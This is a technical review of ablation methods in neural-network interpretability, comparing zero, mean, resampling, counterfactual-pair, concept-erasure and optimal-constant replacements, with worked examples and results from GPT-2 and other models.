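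A researcher who resamples several units at once can take all their values from one donor, which preserves the correlations among them, or use a separate donor for each. Separate donors don't always make the test stricter, because breaking correlations can reduce variation. If $u$ and $v$ are always equal and each has variance $\sigma^2$, their sum has variance $4\sigma^2$, but separate donors reduce this to $2\sigma^2$. Redwood Research warns that when the variation is harmful noise, this reduction can make a model perform better than it should, and so make a wrong explanation of how it works look better.

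### Causal scrubbing

Ordinary resampling tests whether a unit matters. Causal scrubbing extends resampling to test claims about what a unit represents. If a researcher thinks a unit represents only one property of the input, the unit's value from any other input with that property should be an acceptable replacement.

Redwood Research illustrates this with a small network that receives three numbers. The hypothesis is that component A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, B does the same for the second number, D combines the two checks with an "or", and C is irrelevant. On the input (5, 6, 7), the researcher may replace A's activation with its activation on (8, 0, 4), because the first number is greater than 3 in both. C's activation may come from any input. The algorithm works backwards from the output, picking a random permitted input at every step, and makes all the replacements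 in a single run. If the hypothesis is right, the network should perform about as well as before.

Replacing a unit's value with one from another input helps when the unit's level conveys information. In the invented maze example, the channel sits at 4, 8 or 12 depending on which of three targets the agent is after. If the replacement values come equally from mazes with each target, two out of three will be the level for a wrong target, so resampling is more likely to misdirect the agent than to leave it without a target. If the channel represents only the target, the agent should behave normally when the values come from mazes with the same target. If it doesn't, the channel's variation around each level must matter too.

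Redwood Research tried the method on a small transformer that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. A score of 100% meant that the scrubbed model did as well as the original, and 0% meant that it did as well as the original with its labels shuffled. Two partial versions of the explanation scored 88% and 84%, and the full version scored 72%. More specific explanations permit more replacements, and the full one mixed activations from up to 51 inputs in a single run. The team also used a two-layer language model to test a standard account of induction heads, which are attention heads that help a model continue a sequence it has seen before. The account recovered 35% of performance at first, and 86% after the team allowed information to travel along several more routes.

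It's less clear how to interpret these percentages. One of the researchers later wrote that their biggest regret about the project was thinking they knew what the numbers meant. The method also can't distinguish two properties that always occur together in the data, because they allow the same donors. If an explanation leaves out components that only suppress a useful heuristic, scrubbing may disable those components and raise the score.

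### Choosing a donor that matches the input

Matching the donor to the input makes strange combinations less likely, but everything that the two have in common survives the ablation. Consider again the unit with a level of 4 in prose and 12 in computer code, and a standard deviation of 1 within each. Over equal amounts of both, its mean is 8 and its variance is 17, of which 16 comes from the difference between prose and code. For a linear reader with weight 1, the costs are:

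| Replacement | Average cost | What the new value still reveals about the input |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 81 | Nothing |
| Mean over all text | 17 | Nothing |
| Value from any text | 34 | Nothing |
| Mean over the same kind of text | 1 | Whether it is prose or code |
| Value from the same kind of text | 2 | Whether it is prose or code |

Matched donors are suitable for measuring what the unit contributes within prose, but not for testing whether the network relies on the unit to recognise code, because a value taken from another code input can still indicate that the input is code.

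Token position is often the most important thing to match. If replacement values came from random positions for the channel that is 2,557 on the first of 4,096 tokens and zero on the rest, the first token would nearly always receive zero, as in zero ablation. Any other token would receive 2,557 about once in 4,096 draws. Matching positions prevents both, but the network can still use this channel to identify the first token.

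Counterfactual pairs match the donor even more closely to the original prompt. For each prompt, the researcher writes a partner that differs only in the detail under study, and takes the replacement value from that partner. In one prompt from the GPT-2 task, Mary and John go to a store, Mary gives someone an apple, and the model has to supply the name "John". The partner prompt changes only the names. Sentence structure and token positions stay the same, so the inserted activation should fit well with the model's other activations.

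If the unit's activations on the two prompts have the same mean and variance and a correlation of $\rho$, the cost for a linear reader is

$$2w^2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$$

With unrelated donors, $\rho$ is 0 and the factor of two returns. At a correlation of 0.5 the damage equals that of mean ablation, and at 0.9 it is a fifth of that. Low damage may therefore mean that the unit hardly matters, or that its activation is nearly the same on both prompts. Because of this ambiguity, Li and Janson class the method as a partial ablation. They also point out that someone has to devise the pairs separately for each task, and that suitable pairs may not exist for some tasks.

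Even so, they regard well-made counterfactual pairs as the best of the earlier methods for isolating lost information. In their GPT-2 experiment, the ranking of components by counterfactual pairs had a correlation of 0.825 with the ranking by mean ablation, 0.828 with ordinary resampling, and only 0.590 with zero ablation. So on this task, the choice between the mean and a random donor mattered much less than the choice between either and zero.

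### Removing one concept

A researcher may want to remove only one concept from a set of activations, such as whether a word is a noun, and keep everything else. *LEACE* (2023) gives a formula for doing this. It rests on a proof that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess at the concept if, and only if, the average activations are the same for every class. For nouns and verbs, say, the average activation vector over nouns would have to equal the average over verbs. Among the affine edits (a linear map plus a constant) that achieve this, LEACE is the one that changes the activations least:

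$$r(x) = x - W^{+}PW\,(x-\mathbb{E}[X])$$

Here $x$ is a vector of activations. The matrix $W$ rescales the activations so that they have equal variance in every direction, $P$ picks out the directions that vary with the concept, and $W^{+}$ reverses the rescaling. The formula acts on the difference between $x$ and the mean, so an activation vector at the mean doesn't change, even if it is far from zero.

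With two units the formula becomes quite simple. Suppose the class averages differ in unit $u$ but not in unit $v$. LEACE then leaves $v$ alone and replaces $u$ with

$$u_{\text{new}} = \mu_u + \frac{\text{Cov}(u,v)}{\text{Var}(v)}(v-\mu_v)$$

which is the best linear prediction of $u$ from $v$. If $u$ averages 10, $v$ averages 5 and the slope is 0.5, then on an input where $v$ is 7 the new value of $u$ is 11. Mean ablation would set it to 10 and ignore $v$. In this case LEACE works like a conditional replacement, because it keeps the part of $u$ that follows from $v$ and removes the rest.

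Many researchers instead erase a concept by subtracting the activations' component along its direction. *MidSteer* (2026) shows that this is a special case of LEACE, for activations that average zero and have equal variance in all directions. An always-active unit does not average zero. If its mean is 10, subtracting the whole component along its direction is zero ablation.

LEACE guarantees nothing about nonlinear readers. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that a small neural network may still recover the concept after a LEACE edit. For example, a unit might always be at 10 when a concept is absent, and at 9 or 11 equally often when it is present. Both averages are 10, so LEACE would remove nothing, but a reader that responds only to values between 9 and 11 would separate the two cases perfectly.

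### Marginal or conditional?

Researchers who explain models by removing input features have long disagreed about where the replacement values should come from. Marginal replacement, like ordinary resampling, draws a feature's value from its overall distribution, regardless of the other features. Conditional replacement draws only from values that occur together with those of the remaining features.

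The main objection to marginal draws is that they create impossible cases. Hooker and Mentch give the example of a dataset that records sex and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy column means testing the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women. *shapr* (2025), which presents a software package for conditional explanations, argues that a model's output on such cases has little practical relevance.

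Hooker and Mentch also showed that these cases distort the results. They simulated data using ten features with known effects and made two of the features strongly correlated. When they shuffled one feature at a time, random forests and neural networks made the correlated pair look more important than three other features with exactly the same effect. Linear regression ranked all of them correctly. Shuffling had produced combinations of the correlated features that were absent from the training data, and the more flexible models' predictions for those combinations were unreliable. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) repeats a test of this kind and also finds that unrestricted shuffling gives wrong scores for the correlated pair.

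*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) makes a more formal case for conditional draws. It treats a prediction from some of the features as an estimate of a probability given only those features. Under the laws of probability, the only way to remove the other features is then to average the model's output over their conditional distribution given the features that remain. Replacing a feature with its mean approximates this if the features are independent and the model is linear, which Covert and colleagues say is rarely true.

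Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, take the opposite side, with a very small example. A model has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and simply outputs the first:

$$f(x_1,x_2) = x_1$$

In the data, the two inputs are always equal. When both are 1, the output is 0.5 above its average. Shapley values divide this difference between the inputs by averaging each input's contribution over every order in which the inputs could be added. With conditional draws, each input gets 0.25, although the model ignores $x_2$. With marginal draws, $x_1$ gets the full 0.5.

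Conditional draws give misleading results here because each input determines the other. If a researcher removes $x_1$ and keeps $x_2$, the conditional draw restores the original value of $x_1$. This makes $x_1$ look dispensable and $x_2$ look sufficient, even though the model uses $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$. Janzing and colleagues argue that setting an algorithm's input is an intervention, so it should break the link with the other inputs, as marginal draws do.

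Hooker and Mentch derived what conditional draws measure in a linear model. The increase in error is still twice the squared weight times a variance, but only the variance that remains once the other features are known. This variance is zero for two features that are always equal, so each looks unimportant even if the model would fail with both removed. The most reliable check they know of is to remove correlated features together and retrain the model.

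*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the choice between marginal and conditional replacement depends on the purpose. In one experiment, a model predicted loan defaults, and simulated applicants changed the features ranked most important for their own predictions. Following the marginal rankings reduced the predicted risk much more, because the conditional rankings gave credit to features that the model didn't use. In a second experiment, 40 out of 1,000 genes determined a simulated response to a drug. Conditional rankings found more of the 40, because they spread credit across correlated genes, including some that the model didn't use.

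On this view, a researcher who wants to know how a trained network works should prefer marginal draws. But a network's activations depend on one another much more tightly than most columns in a dataset do. Li and Janson note that some internal components are fully determined by others. Conditioning on all the other units would return such a component's original value and make it look useless, while marginal draws ignore the other units and can produce values that conflict with them. Matching on a few properties, such as position or type of text, is a workable compromise, provided the researcher states which ones.

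### Does leaving the normal range spoil the conclusion?

Grant and colleagues found that three common kinds of intervention all push a model's activations away from their natural distribution by more than the natural variation between samples. They don't regard this as harmful in itself, since a disturbance that later layers ignore doesn't affect the output. It can do harm when it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on ordinary inputs of the relevant kind.

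To show this, they built a small circuit that sorts inputs into classes A and B, then tried to turn B inputs into A inputs by adding the average difference between the classes. The circuit's answer changed to A as intended, but for one of the two B inputs, it changed only because of a neuron that is never active on real A inputs. A researcher who looked only at the output would have concluded that the average difference captures how the circuit recognises A.

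Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether researchers could detect such cases in language models. They planted hidden pathways that were inactive on every test prompt in four models, from GPT-2 small to the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-7B. They then intervened on the models about 1.4 million times, trying to make changes such as turning a singular verb into a plural one or "he" into "she". They switched off the planted pathways to determine which successful interventions depended on them.

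An activation's distance from normal ones, the obvious warning sign, did not identify successes through planted pathways. Liu and Chen scored each detector by how often it ranked such a success above a genuine one, so guessing would score 0.5. On the pronoun task, distance from the nearest normal activations scored between 0.21 and 0.46, meaning that successes through planted pathways tended to be closer to normal than genuine ones.

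Checking the effect on later neurons worked better. Liu and Chen reran each intervention while holding every later neuron within its normal range for the answer the model gave, and measured how much of the effect disappeared. This measure scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside their ranges. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. Resampling also creates unusual combinations of individually normal activations at the point where it acts, so checking only whether each activation is within its normal range could easily miss them.

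In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal ranges. This is reassuring for these models, although the check can't rule out unusual combinations of normal values. In Qwen2.5-7B, Liu and Chen excluded the directions most likely to carry the real signal, then searched for another direction that would change the verb. But about 30% of the successful changes depended on later neurons being outside their normal ranges.

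## Choosing the constant that does least damage

Researchers usually choose zero, a mean or a value from a donor input before they measure any damage. In optimal ablation, which Li and Janson introduced in 2024, the researcher instead searches for the constant that does the least damage and counts only that damage as the unit's importance.

The method answers a particular question: how well could the model have done on a task without this unit? Li and Janson measure performance against the full model's own predictions and change nothing in the model except the unit's value. They require a total ablation, meaning that the replacement is statistically independent of the input. Among all replacements that satisfy this, they want the one that gives the best performance. For a constant replacement, that is

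$$a^* = \arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{M}_A(x,a),\ \mathcal{M}(x)\big)\right]$$

where $\mathcal{M}(x)$ and $\mathcal{M}_A(x,a)$ are again the outputs without and with the ablation, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. For language models the loss is the KL divergence, which measures how far one set of predicted probabilities is from another. The average loss is called the loss gap, and it can't fall below zero, because the unablated model matches itself perfectly. If Li and Janson had compared the outputs with correct answers instead, removing a unit could have looked like an improvement.

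### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson illustrate their two sources of damage, deletion and spoofing, with a classifier that has two possible inputs and relies entirely on one unit to tell them apart. Normally it gives the right label a probability of 1. Deletion is the loss of the unit's information. A model that made the best possible prediction without that information would give each label a probability of 0.5, for a KL divergence of log 2, or about 0.69. If a researcher instead inserts the unit's value from the other input, the model gives the wrong label a probability of 1 and the divergence is infinite. The extra damage is spoofing, because the inserted value misrepresents the input. That value is within the unit's usual range, so keeping activations in that range doesn't prevent spoofing.

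Every total ablation deletes all the information the unit carried about the input. Li and Janson argue that if one total ablation does more damage than another, the difference must come from spoofing, so the least damaging one gives the best estimate of the damage caused by deletion alone.

They also prove that no total ablation can beat the best constant. Let $g(a)$ be the average loss over inputs when the unit is held at $a$. Because a random replacement $A$ is independent of the input, its expected loss is the average of $g$ over the values that $A$ takes. No value of $g$ is smaller than $g(a^*)$, so

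$$\mathbb{E}[g(A)] \geq g(a^*)$$

This covers resampling, as well as zero and mean ablation, where $A$ always takes the same value. It doesn't cover counterfactual pairs, whose replacement values depend on the input.

The proof also assumes that the researcher scores each draw separately. Suppose every value of the unit makes the two-label classifier certain of one label or the other. Any constant then gives an infinite loss, but averaging the predictions from many donors before scoring them would give probabilities near 0.5 and a loss near 0.69.

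### When the mean loses to a random donor

If $a$ is 9 on 90% of inputs and 29 on the other 10%, the reader $\max(0, 12-a)$ from the discussion of zero ablation normally outputs 3 when $a$ is 9 and 0 when $a$ is 29.

| Replacement | Value of $a$ | Reader's output | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 12 | 87.3 |
| Mean | 11 | 1 | 3.7 |
| Value from another input | 9 or 29 | 3 or 0 | 1.62 |
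| Most common value | 9 | 3 | 0.9 |
| Best constant | 9.3 | 2.7 | 0.81 |

Resampling does twice as much damage as the mean for a linear reader, but less than half as much here. The rare value of 29 pulls the mean up to 11, even though 29 has the same effect on the reader as 13, because the reader outputs 0 for anything above 12. If the rare value were 49, the mean would be 13, so replacing the feature with its mean would make the reader output 0 on every input, and the error would rise to 8.1. The errors for resampling and for the best constant wouldn't change.

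The best constant makes the reader output 2.7, its average output on ordinary inputs. The remaining error of 0.81 is the variance of the reader's output on those inputs, and resampling gives exactly twice that error.

The best constant also depends on the function that takes the unit's activation $a$ as input. For $\max(0, a-12)$, which responds only to the rare high value, the best constant is 13.7. So a histogram of the unit's activations isn't enough to find the best constant.

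### Finding the constant

Li and Janson start at the unit's mean and use gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the constant a small step in the direction that reduces the loss. In the example, the loss has a slope of 3.4 at $c = 11$, so a step size of 0.25 moves the constant to 10.15. The next step moves it to 9.725. Each step halves the constant's distance from 9.3.

The search can fail if it starts from the mean. If the rare value is 49 and the mean is 13, the reader outputs 0 at the mean and at every nearby value, so the slope is zero and the search never moves. A unit in a real network has many readers, which makes a flat starting point less likely, and Li and Janson report that the search works well in practice. Still, a search that settled on a poor constant would overstate the unit's importance.

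Asiaee gives an approximate formula that needs no search:

$$c^* = \frac{\sum_s h_s a_s - \sum_s g_s}{\sum_s h_s}$$

Here $a_s$ is the unit's activation on input $s$, and $g_s$ and $h_s$ are the slope and curvature of the loss at that activation. When the loss compares the network with its own normal output, the slopes are zero, and the formula becomes an average of the activations weighted by curvature. In the example, the curvature is zero at 29 because the reader is flat there, so the formula gives 9. Using 9 gives a loss of 0.9 instead of 0.81, and the formula still gives 9 if the rare value moves to 49.

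In a transformer, the constant is usually a list of numbers, and each token position may have its own list. Li and Janson fitted one list for each position up to the length of the shortest prompt, and one more shared by all later positions.

### The test on GPT-2

Li and Janson compared six replacements in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, the earlier task of identifying who receives an object. They ablated each of the model's 144 attention heads and 12 feed-forward blocks separately and compared the results with those from counterfactual pairs.

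| Replacement | Rank correlation with counterfactual pairs | Average loss gap | Best constant's gap as a share of this one (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 0.0584 | 11.1% |
| Mean | 0.825 | 0.0405 | 33.0% |
| Value from another input | 0.828 | 0.0559 | 17.7% |
| Mean over altered prompts | 0.833 | 0.0412 | 31.7% |
| Best constant | 0.907 | 0.0035 | 100% |
| Counterfactual pair | 1 | 0.0296 | 88.9% |

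For the median component, Li and Janson's choice of a better constant removed about two-thirds of the damage from mean ablation and almost nine-tenths of the damage from zero ablation. By their definition, all the damage removed this way was spoofing.

The correlation of 0.907 is encouraging, but counterfactual pairs are an imperfect standard. The partner prompt supplies other names, so its activations can point the model towards a wrong answer. A counterfactual pair removes less information than the best constant does, yet its average loss gap was more than eight times as large. Li and Janson take this as evidence that most of that loss comes from spoofing. For the median component, the loss gap was nearly as large under the best constant as under the counterfactual pair, so a minority of components must account for most of the difference in the averages.

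### The most common value

In peak ablation, Pochinkov and colleagues hold a neuron at its most common value so that a long tail of activations doesn't skew the constant. They sort the neuron's activations into narrow bins and use the centre of the fullest one. This takes less computation than optimising the constant because it needs no loss function or gradient descent.

Pochinkov and colleagues tested this by ablating randomly chosen neurons inside the attention heads of three language models and one image classifier, ViT. These are the accuracies, in per cent, after they had ablated half of the neurons:

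| Replacement | OPT 1.3B | Mistral 7B | ViT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.05 | 60.05 | 80.32 | 73.04 |
| Most common value | 44.54 | 51.30 | 47.72 | 52.55 |
| Mean | 42.39 | 49.71 | 48.65 | 51.10 |
| Zero | 41.77 | 48.03 | 48.65 | 48.69 |
| Values from random inputs (best version) | 29.90 | 27.01 | 39.29 | 24.83 |

The most common value did best in all three language models, beating the mean by a point or two. In ViT, the most common value, the mean and zero did not differ significantly. With 90% of neurons ablated in RoBERTa, however, the most common value left an accuracy of only 6.37%, against 10.46% for the mean and 11.20% for zero. Most of these neurons have activations centred on zero, so the three values are often close together. A test on neurons whose activations have long tails would be more informative.

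The last row isn't a fair test of ordinary resampling because its replacement values came from random characters, random tokens, generated text or random pixels. These are very different from the inputs the researchers tested the models on.

### Tracing facts and finding circuits

Li and Janson also used optimal constants to locate where GPT-2 XL recalls facts, such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in. In the usual method, researchers add noise to the tokens that name the subject, restore the normal activations of a few layers, and measure how much of the right answer's probability returns. Li and Janson instead replaced the subject's tokens with a trained constant. They fitted the constant on 60% of the prompts and tested it on the rest, to guard against overfitting its many adjustable numbers.

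The constant separated important layers from unimportant ones more sharply than noise did. With the constant, restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, whereas with noise no group of five attention layers recovered more than 20.2%. Around layers 15 to 23, the average recovery was 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise.

The constant did more damage than the noise. It reduced the average probability of the correct answer from 30.6% to 8.7%, while the noise reduced it to 12.3%. This doesn't contradict the proof, because noise is only a partial ablation.

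Li and Janson find circuits by jointly training the probability that each connection belongs in the circuit and the constants that replace everything outside it. On the GPT-2 naming task, circuits with 1,000 connections had a loss 62% lower with optimal constants than with means, and 32% lower than with counterfactual pairs. Some improvement over means is guaranteed if the search works, since it could have chosen the means. The lower loss therefore doesn't prove that the method found a truer circuit.

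*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for such methods, provides an independent comparison of three baselines. The researchers used each baseline to estimate the importance of every connection from gradients, then built circuits of many sizes. In the first three columns below, the score measures how far the circuits' behaviour was from the full model's, so lower is better. The last column is for a model that the researchers trained to contain a known circuit. Its score is the chance that the method ranks a connection in that circuit above one outside it, so higher is better.

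| Baseline in the search | GPT-2, naming task | Qwen-2.5, naming task | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.78 |
| Optimal constant | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Counterfactual pair | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |

Optimal constants beat means by a clear margin only on multiple choice. Counterfactual pairs beat both in all three behavioural tests, but Mueller and colleagues used counterfactual pairs to evaluate every circuit in those tests, which they say favours circuits found the same way. When circuits were compared with the known circuit, which avoids this bias, counterfactual pairs scored slightly worse than the other two.

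They also tested a version that needs less computation, in which they fitted the constants beforehand instead of training them together with the circuit. They describe optimal ablation as too slow to run on larger models, which may be why it remains uncommon. Li and Subramani list it among the alternatives but use zeros and means. *Thinking Sparks!* leaves it for future work, even though the mean ablations in its early trials barely distinguished one group of heads from another.

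Small models are an easier case. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) adapted Li and Janson's search to turn small transformers into short, readable programs. They removed as many inputs to each operation as they could, replacing many of them with constants stored in the program. They accepted a result only if the simplified version matched the original model's answers on at least 90% of inputs. This often worked for models that could handle longer inputs than they had seen in training, but failed for the others. The stored constants cause no confusion here because they are part of the finished program.

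### What the smallest loss leaves out

Optimal ablation, like mean ablation, does not count supplying a constant that the model depends on as part of a unit's importance. In the earlier two-unit example, unit A scores 1 under both methods. The massive activations of LLaMA2-7B would almost certainly score close to zero under optimal ablation too, since the best constants should do at least as well as the means.

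Some spoofing can also remain, as Li and Janson acknowledge. The best constant is a compromise between possible inputs, as 9.3 is in the skewed example, but a compromise may not exist. If a reader responds in one way to every value below 10 and in another way to every value above it, any constant triggers one of those responses, whatever the input. Even the smallest loss gap may therefore overstate how much the missing information matters.

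One could instead train a network with dropout, which sets random units to zero, so that later layers learn to treat zero as a sign of missing information. Li and Janson object that this produces a different network from the one under study. Dropout also encourages many units to do the same job, which makes each one's role harder to find.

The more serious worry is that optimisation may find a new way to do the task. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) raises this worry about pruning that replaces units with zeros or means, citing the strong lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large network with random weights already contains smaller networks that can do a task without training. Choosing which parts to keep might then be enough to build a solution that the full model never uses. Trained constants give the search even more freedom. Li and Janson concede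 that their method could activate unused mechanisms, but think a model is unlikely to have many of them for a complex task, because the redundancy would waste capacity. The lottery ticket results make that argument less reassuring for large circuits than for single units, where a researcher has only one constant to adjust.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) defines unimportance in nearly the opposite way. It splits a model's weight matrices into subcomponents and gives each an importance between 0 and 1. If a subcomponent's importance is 0, the model's output should stay about the same whether that subcomponent is present, removed or anything in between, in every combination with the others. There are too many combinations to test them all, so the researchers try random ones and use gradient ascent to find those that do the most damage.

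The two approaches can give different results for units that compensate for each other. Suppose two units always add up to 20 and feed the same linear reader with equal weights. Holding both at their means does no damage, so a search for the least harmful constants would discard the pair. A search for the most harmful combination would ablate only one of them, and the reader's total would vary with the other.

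## Measuring each replacement against the signal it is meant to remove

Optimal ablation selects a replacement based on the damage it does, so researchers can use it without knowing what a unit represents. But they often suspect that a unit carries a specific signal, such as whether a statement is true, and want to remove only that signal. The dose scale that Ahmad and colleagues proposed in October 2026 measures how far a replacement weakens, reverses or exaggerates the signal.

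As in the earlier example with donors, the dose of a replacement value $v$ is

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}$$

where $m$ is the midpoint between the unit's activations on two matched inputs, such as a true statement and a false version of it. To get the sign right, $\Delta$ must be the activation on the partner minus the activation on the input under test. A dose of +1 leaves the unit as it was, and −1 gives it the partner's value, which is a full swap. At 0 the unit sits at the midpoint and no longer distinguishes the two inputs.

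Suppose an always-active unit has an activation of 11 on a true statement and 9 on its false partner. The midpoint is 10 for both. For the true statement, $\Delta$ is −2, so zeroing the unit gives a dose of 2 × 10 / (−2) = −10. For the false statement, $\Delta$ is +2, so the dose is +10.

| Replacement | Dose on the true statement (11) | Dose on the false statement (9) |
|---|---|---|
| Unit's own value | +1 | +1 |
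| Midpoint (10) | 0 | 0 |
| Partner's value | −1 | −1 |
| Dataset mean (10.5) | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Zero | −10 | +10 |

Setting the feature to zero on the true statement shifts it far more than swapping in the false statement's value would. On the false statement, zero exaggerates the existing signal. If low values indicate falsehood, a linear reader receives the same grossly exaggerated "false" in both cases, even though the edit was meant to remove the signal. The dataset mean has a much milder effect, but it still leaves a weak "true" on both statements.

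A smaller contrast again makes the dose more extreme. If the two activations are 10.1 and 9.9, zeroing gives doses of −100 and +100, and even the dataset mean of 10.5 gives +5 and −5. The edit is almost the same size as before, since zeroing moves the unit by 10.1 instead of 11, but the signal has shrunk. A very large dose therefore means that the edit is much larger than the signal under study, which is a reason to doubt that the resulting damage reveals anything about that signal.

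However, the dose doesn't measure how much information survives. Subtracting 10 from this unit on every input keeps all of its variation. The unit's values become 1 and −1, yet the doses are −9 and +11. The dose also doesn't explain the damage when a model depends on a unit's constant value. In LLaMA2-7B, two similar prompts would give nearly the same massive activation, so zeroing it would produce an enormous dose on almost any pair, but the model collapses because it has lost the constant.

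### Where the usual replacements fall

A researcher who holds a unit at one constant gives a different dose to every pair, because the midpoint and the contrast both vary. This applies to the least harmful constant too. Ahmad and colleagues worked out the dose for each of the common methods:

| Replacement | Dose | When it is neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $2m/\Delta$ | Only if the midpoint is 0 |
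| Mean $\bar{a}$ | $2(m-\bar{a})/\Delta$ | On average, if the reference set is balanced |
| Value from a similar input | About +1 or −1 | Only on average over donors |
| Value from general text, where the unit averages $b$ | $2(m-b)/\Delta$ on average | On average, if $b$ equals the midpoint |

They found that the midpoint is rarely zero in units that specialise in a task, so zeroing seldom removes just the contrast.

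The average dose from mean ablation depends on the mix of classes in the reference set. If a fraction $q$ of its inputs belong to the same class as the input under test, the average dose is $2q-1$. The mean of 10.5 in the example would come from a set in which three-quarters of the statements were true, which gives the +0.5 in the table (2 × 0.75 − 1). A balanced set brings the average to 0 but doesn't control the dose for individual pairs. In the models Ahmad and colleagues studied, the dose from mean ablation reached a magnitude of 5.1.

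When resampling draws on similar inputs, a donor from the same class changes almost nothing, while one from the other class swaps in that class's signal. If the two kinds of donor are equally common, the variance of the dose is at least 1. Ahmad and colleagues measured between 1.35 and 2.48, depending on the neuron. Drawing donors from general text can be worse, because resampling preserves an always-active unit's standing level only if the unit is also active at that level on the donors. A unit that is near 10 on the task's prompts may be near 0 elsewhere, and resampling then amounts to zero ablation plus noise.

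In GPT-2 small, two attention heads in layer 9 help copy the right name to the output in the earlier task of naming who receives an object. Mean ablation gave them near-ideal median doses of +0.03 and 0.00, but the dose fell outside the range from −1 to +1 for 40% of the pairs with one head and 8% with the other.

Setting the unit to each pair's midpoint avoids this problem because the dose is then always exactly 0. But the midpoint varies from pair to pair, so it still carries information about whatever the two inputs share. This makes it only a partial ablation, like using counterfactual pairs.

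### A straight line between −1 and +1

Ahmad and colleagues used the scale to study how four models judge short factual statements as true or false. They paired each true statement with a false one that named a different attribute of the same type, and kept the pairs that a model judged correctly on both sides, between 478 and 598 for each model. They measured the verdict by its margin, which is the average logit of the right answer's tokens minus that of the wrong answer's. (A logit is the score a model gives to a token before it converts the scores into probabilities.)

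They call the one or two neurons that carry much of the verdict the core. A full swap of the core reduced the margin, added up over both statements of a pair, by the following amounts:

| Model | Neurons in the core | Margin before the swap | Margin after | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 1 | 7.78 | 3.67 | 52.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | 9.50 | 4.38 | 53.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | 18.76 | 8.46 | 54.9% |
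| Mistral-7B | 2 | 11.59 | 5.03 | 56.6% |

These shares are large for so few neurons, but a swap both removes the right signal and adds the wrong one. Moving the core to dose 0 makes half that change. If the margin responds roughly in proportion, removing the core's signal alone would reduce the margin by about a quarter.

They then searched the models' weights for later units that write words related to truth or falsehood, such as "lie", "genuine" and "wrong", and found 81 that the core could influence. To measure what one of these units contributes at a given dose, they held the core at that dose, replaced the unit's activation with its value on the partner statement at the same dose, and recorded how much the margin fell. The result is positive if the unit supports the right verdict and negative if it opposes it.

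Between −1 and +1, these contributions came close to a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = o_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

Here $E_r$ is the contribution of unit $r$, $o_r$ is its contribution when the core carries no contrast, and $\gamma_r$ is the slope. The intercept $o_r$ can differ between true and false statements, but the slope is the same for both. Ahmad and colleagues call a unit with a negative slope a counterweight, because it works against the core, and a unit with a positive slope a relay.

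One neuron in a late layer of Mistral-7B promotes the word "false". For true statements, the line fitted at doses of +1, 0 and −1 has an intercept of −0.404 and a slope of −0.399.

| Dose on the core | Contribution according to the line | Measured contribution |
|---|---|---|
| +1 (untouched) | −0.80 | −0.77 |
| −1 (full swap) | −0.01 | +0.02 |
| −3 | +0.79 | +1.09 |
| −5 | +1.59 | +1.49 |
| −7 | +2.39 | +1.44 |

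This neuron counteracts the core, so in the unmodified model it weakens the right answer. This effect shrinks as the core's signal fades. Once the core pushes strongly towards the wrong answer, the neuron supports the right one. At the most extreme doses, the neuron's response levels off and the line is no longer useful.

Of the 81 units, 68 had a slope that differed reliably from zero, 52 of them counterweights and 16 relays. A reliable slope shows that a unit responds to the core, but the response may not be straight, and some of the 68 fit the line poorly. Ahmad and colleagues tested straightness better by running new doses of +½ and −½ after fixing the lines. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance in the new results, depending on the model (held-out $R^2$).

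Those doses lie between ones already in the fit, so any smooth curve would predict them reasonably well. Interpolating between the neighboring measured points gave about a quarter of the line's squared error, so the true response bends slightly, although adding a curved term hardly changed the slopes. The data do count against a threshold response for most of these units, in which a unit does nothing until the core fails and then switches on.

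### Why a network seems to repair itself

That matters for self-repair, in which later components seem to compensate for an ablated one. Self-repair makes a low ablation score ambiguous, because the component may be unimportant, or it may be important but something else compensates for its loss.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give a simple way to measure self-repair. A component's direct effect is the amount its own output adds to the logit of the correct next token. If an attention head has a direct effect of 0.5 but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the remaining 0.3 is self-repair.

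*The Hydra Effect* reports experiments on a 7-billion-parameter language model in which researchers resampled whole attention layers while the model completed factual statements. In several examples, removing one attention layer this way caused a later one to increase its support for the model's preferred answer, which the researchers named the Hydra effect. Late feed-forward blocks also changed. They normally reduce the preferred answer's logit, but reduced it less when the attention layers supporting that answer were removed. In the middle layers, where the effects were strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't explain this self-repair.

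The two responses would be hard to tell apart from the final output alone. For example, one circuit might have a late component that always subtracts whatever an early one adds, while another has a late component that stays inactive until the early one fails and then supplies the missing value. Removing the early component leaves the output unchanged in both circuits, but only the second has a backup.

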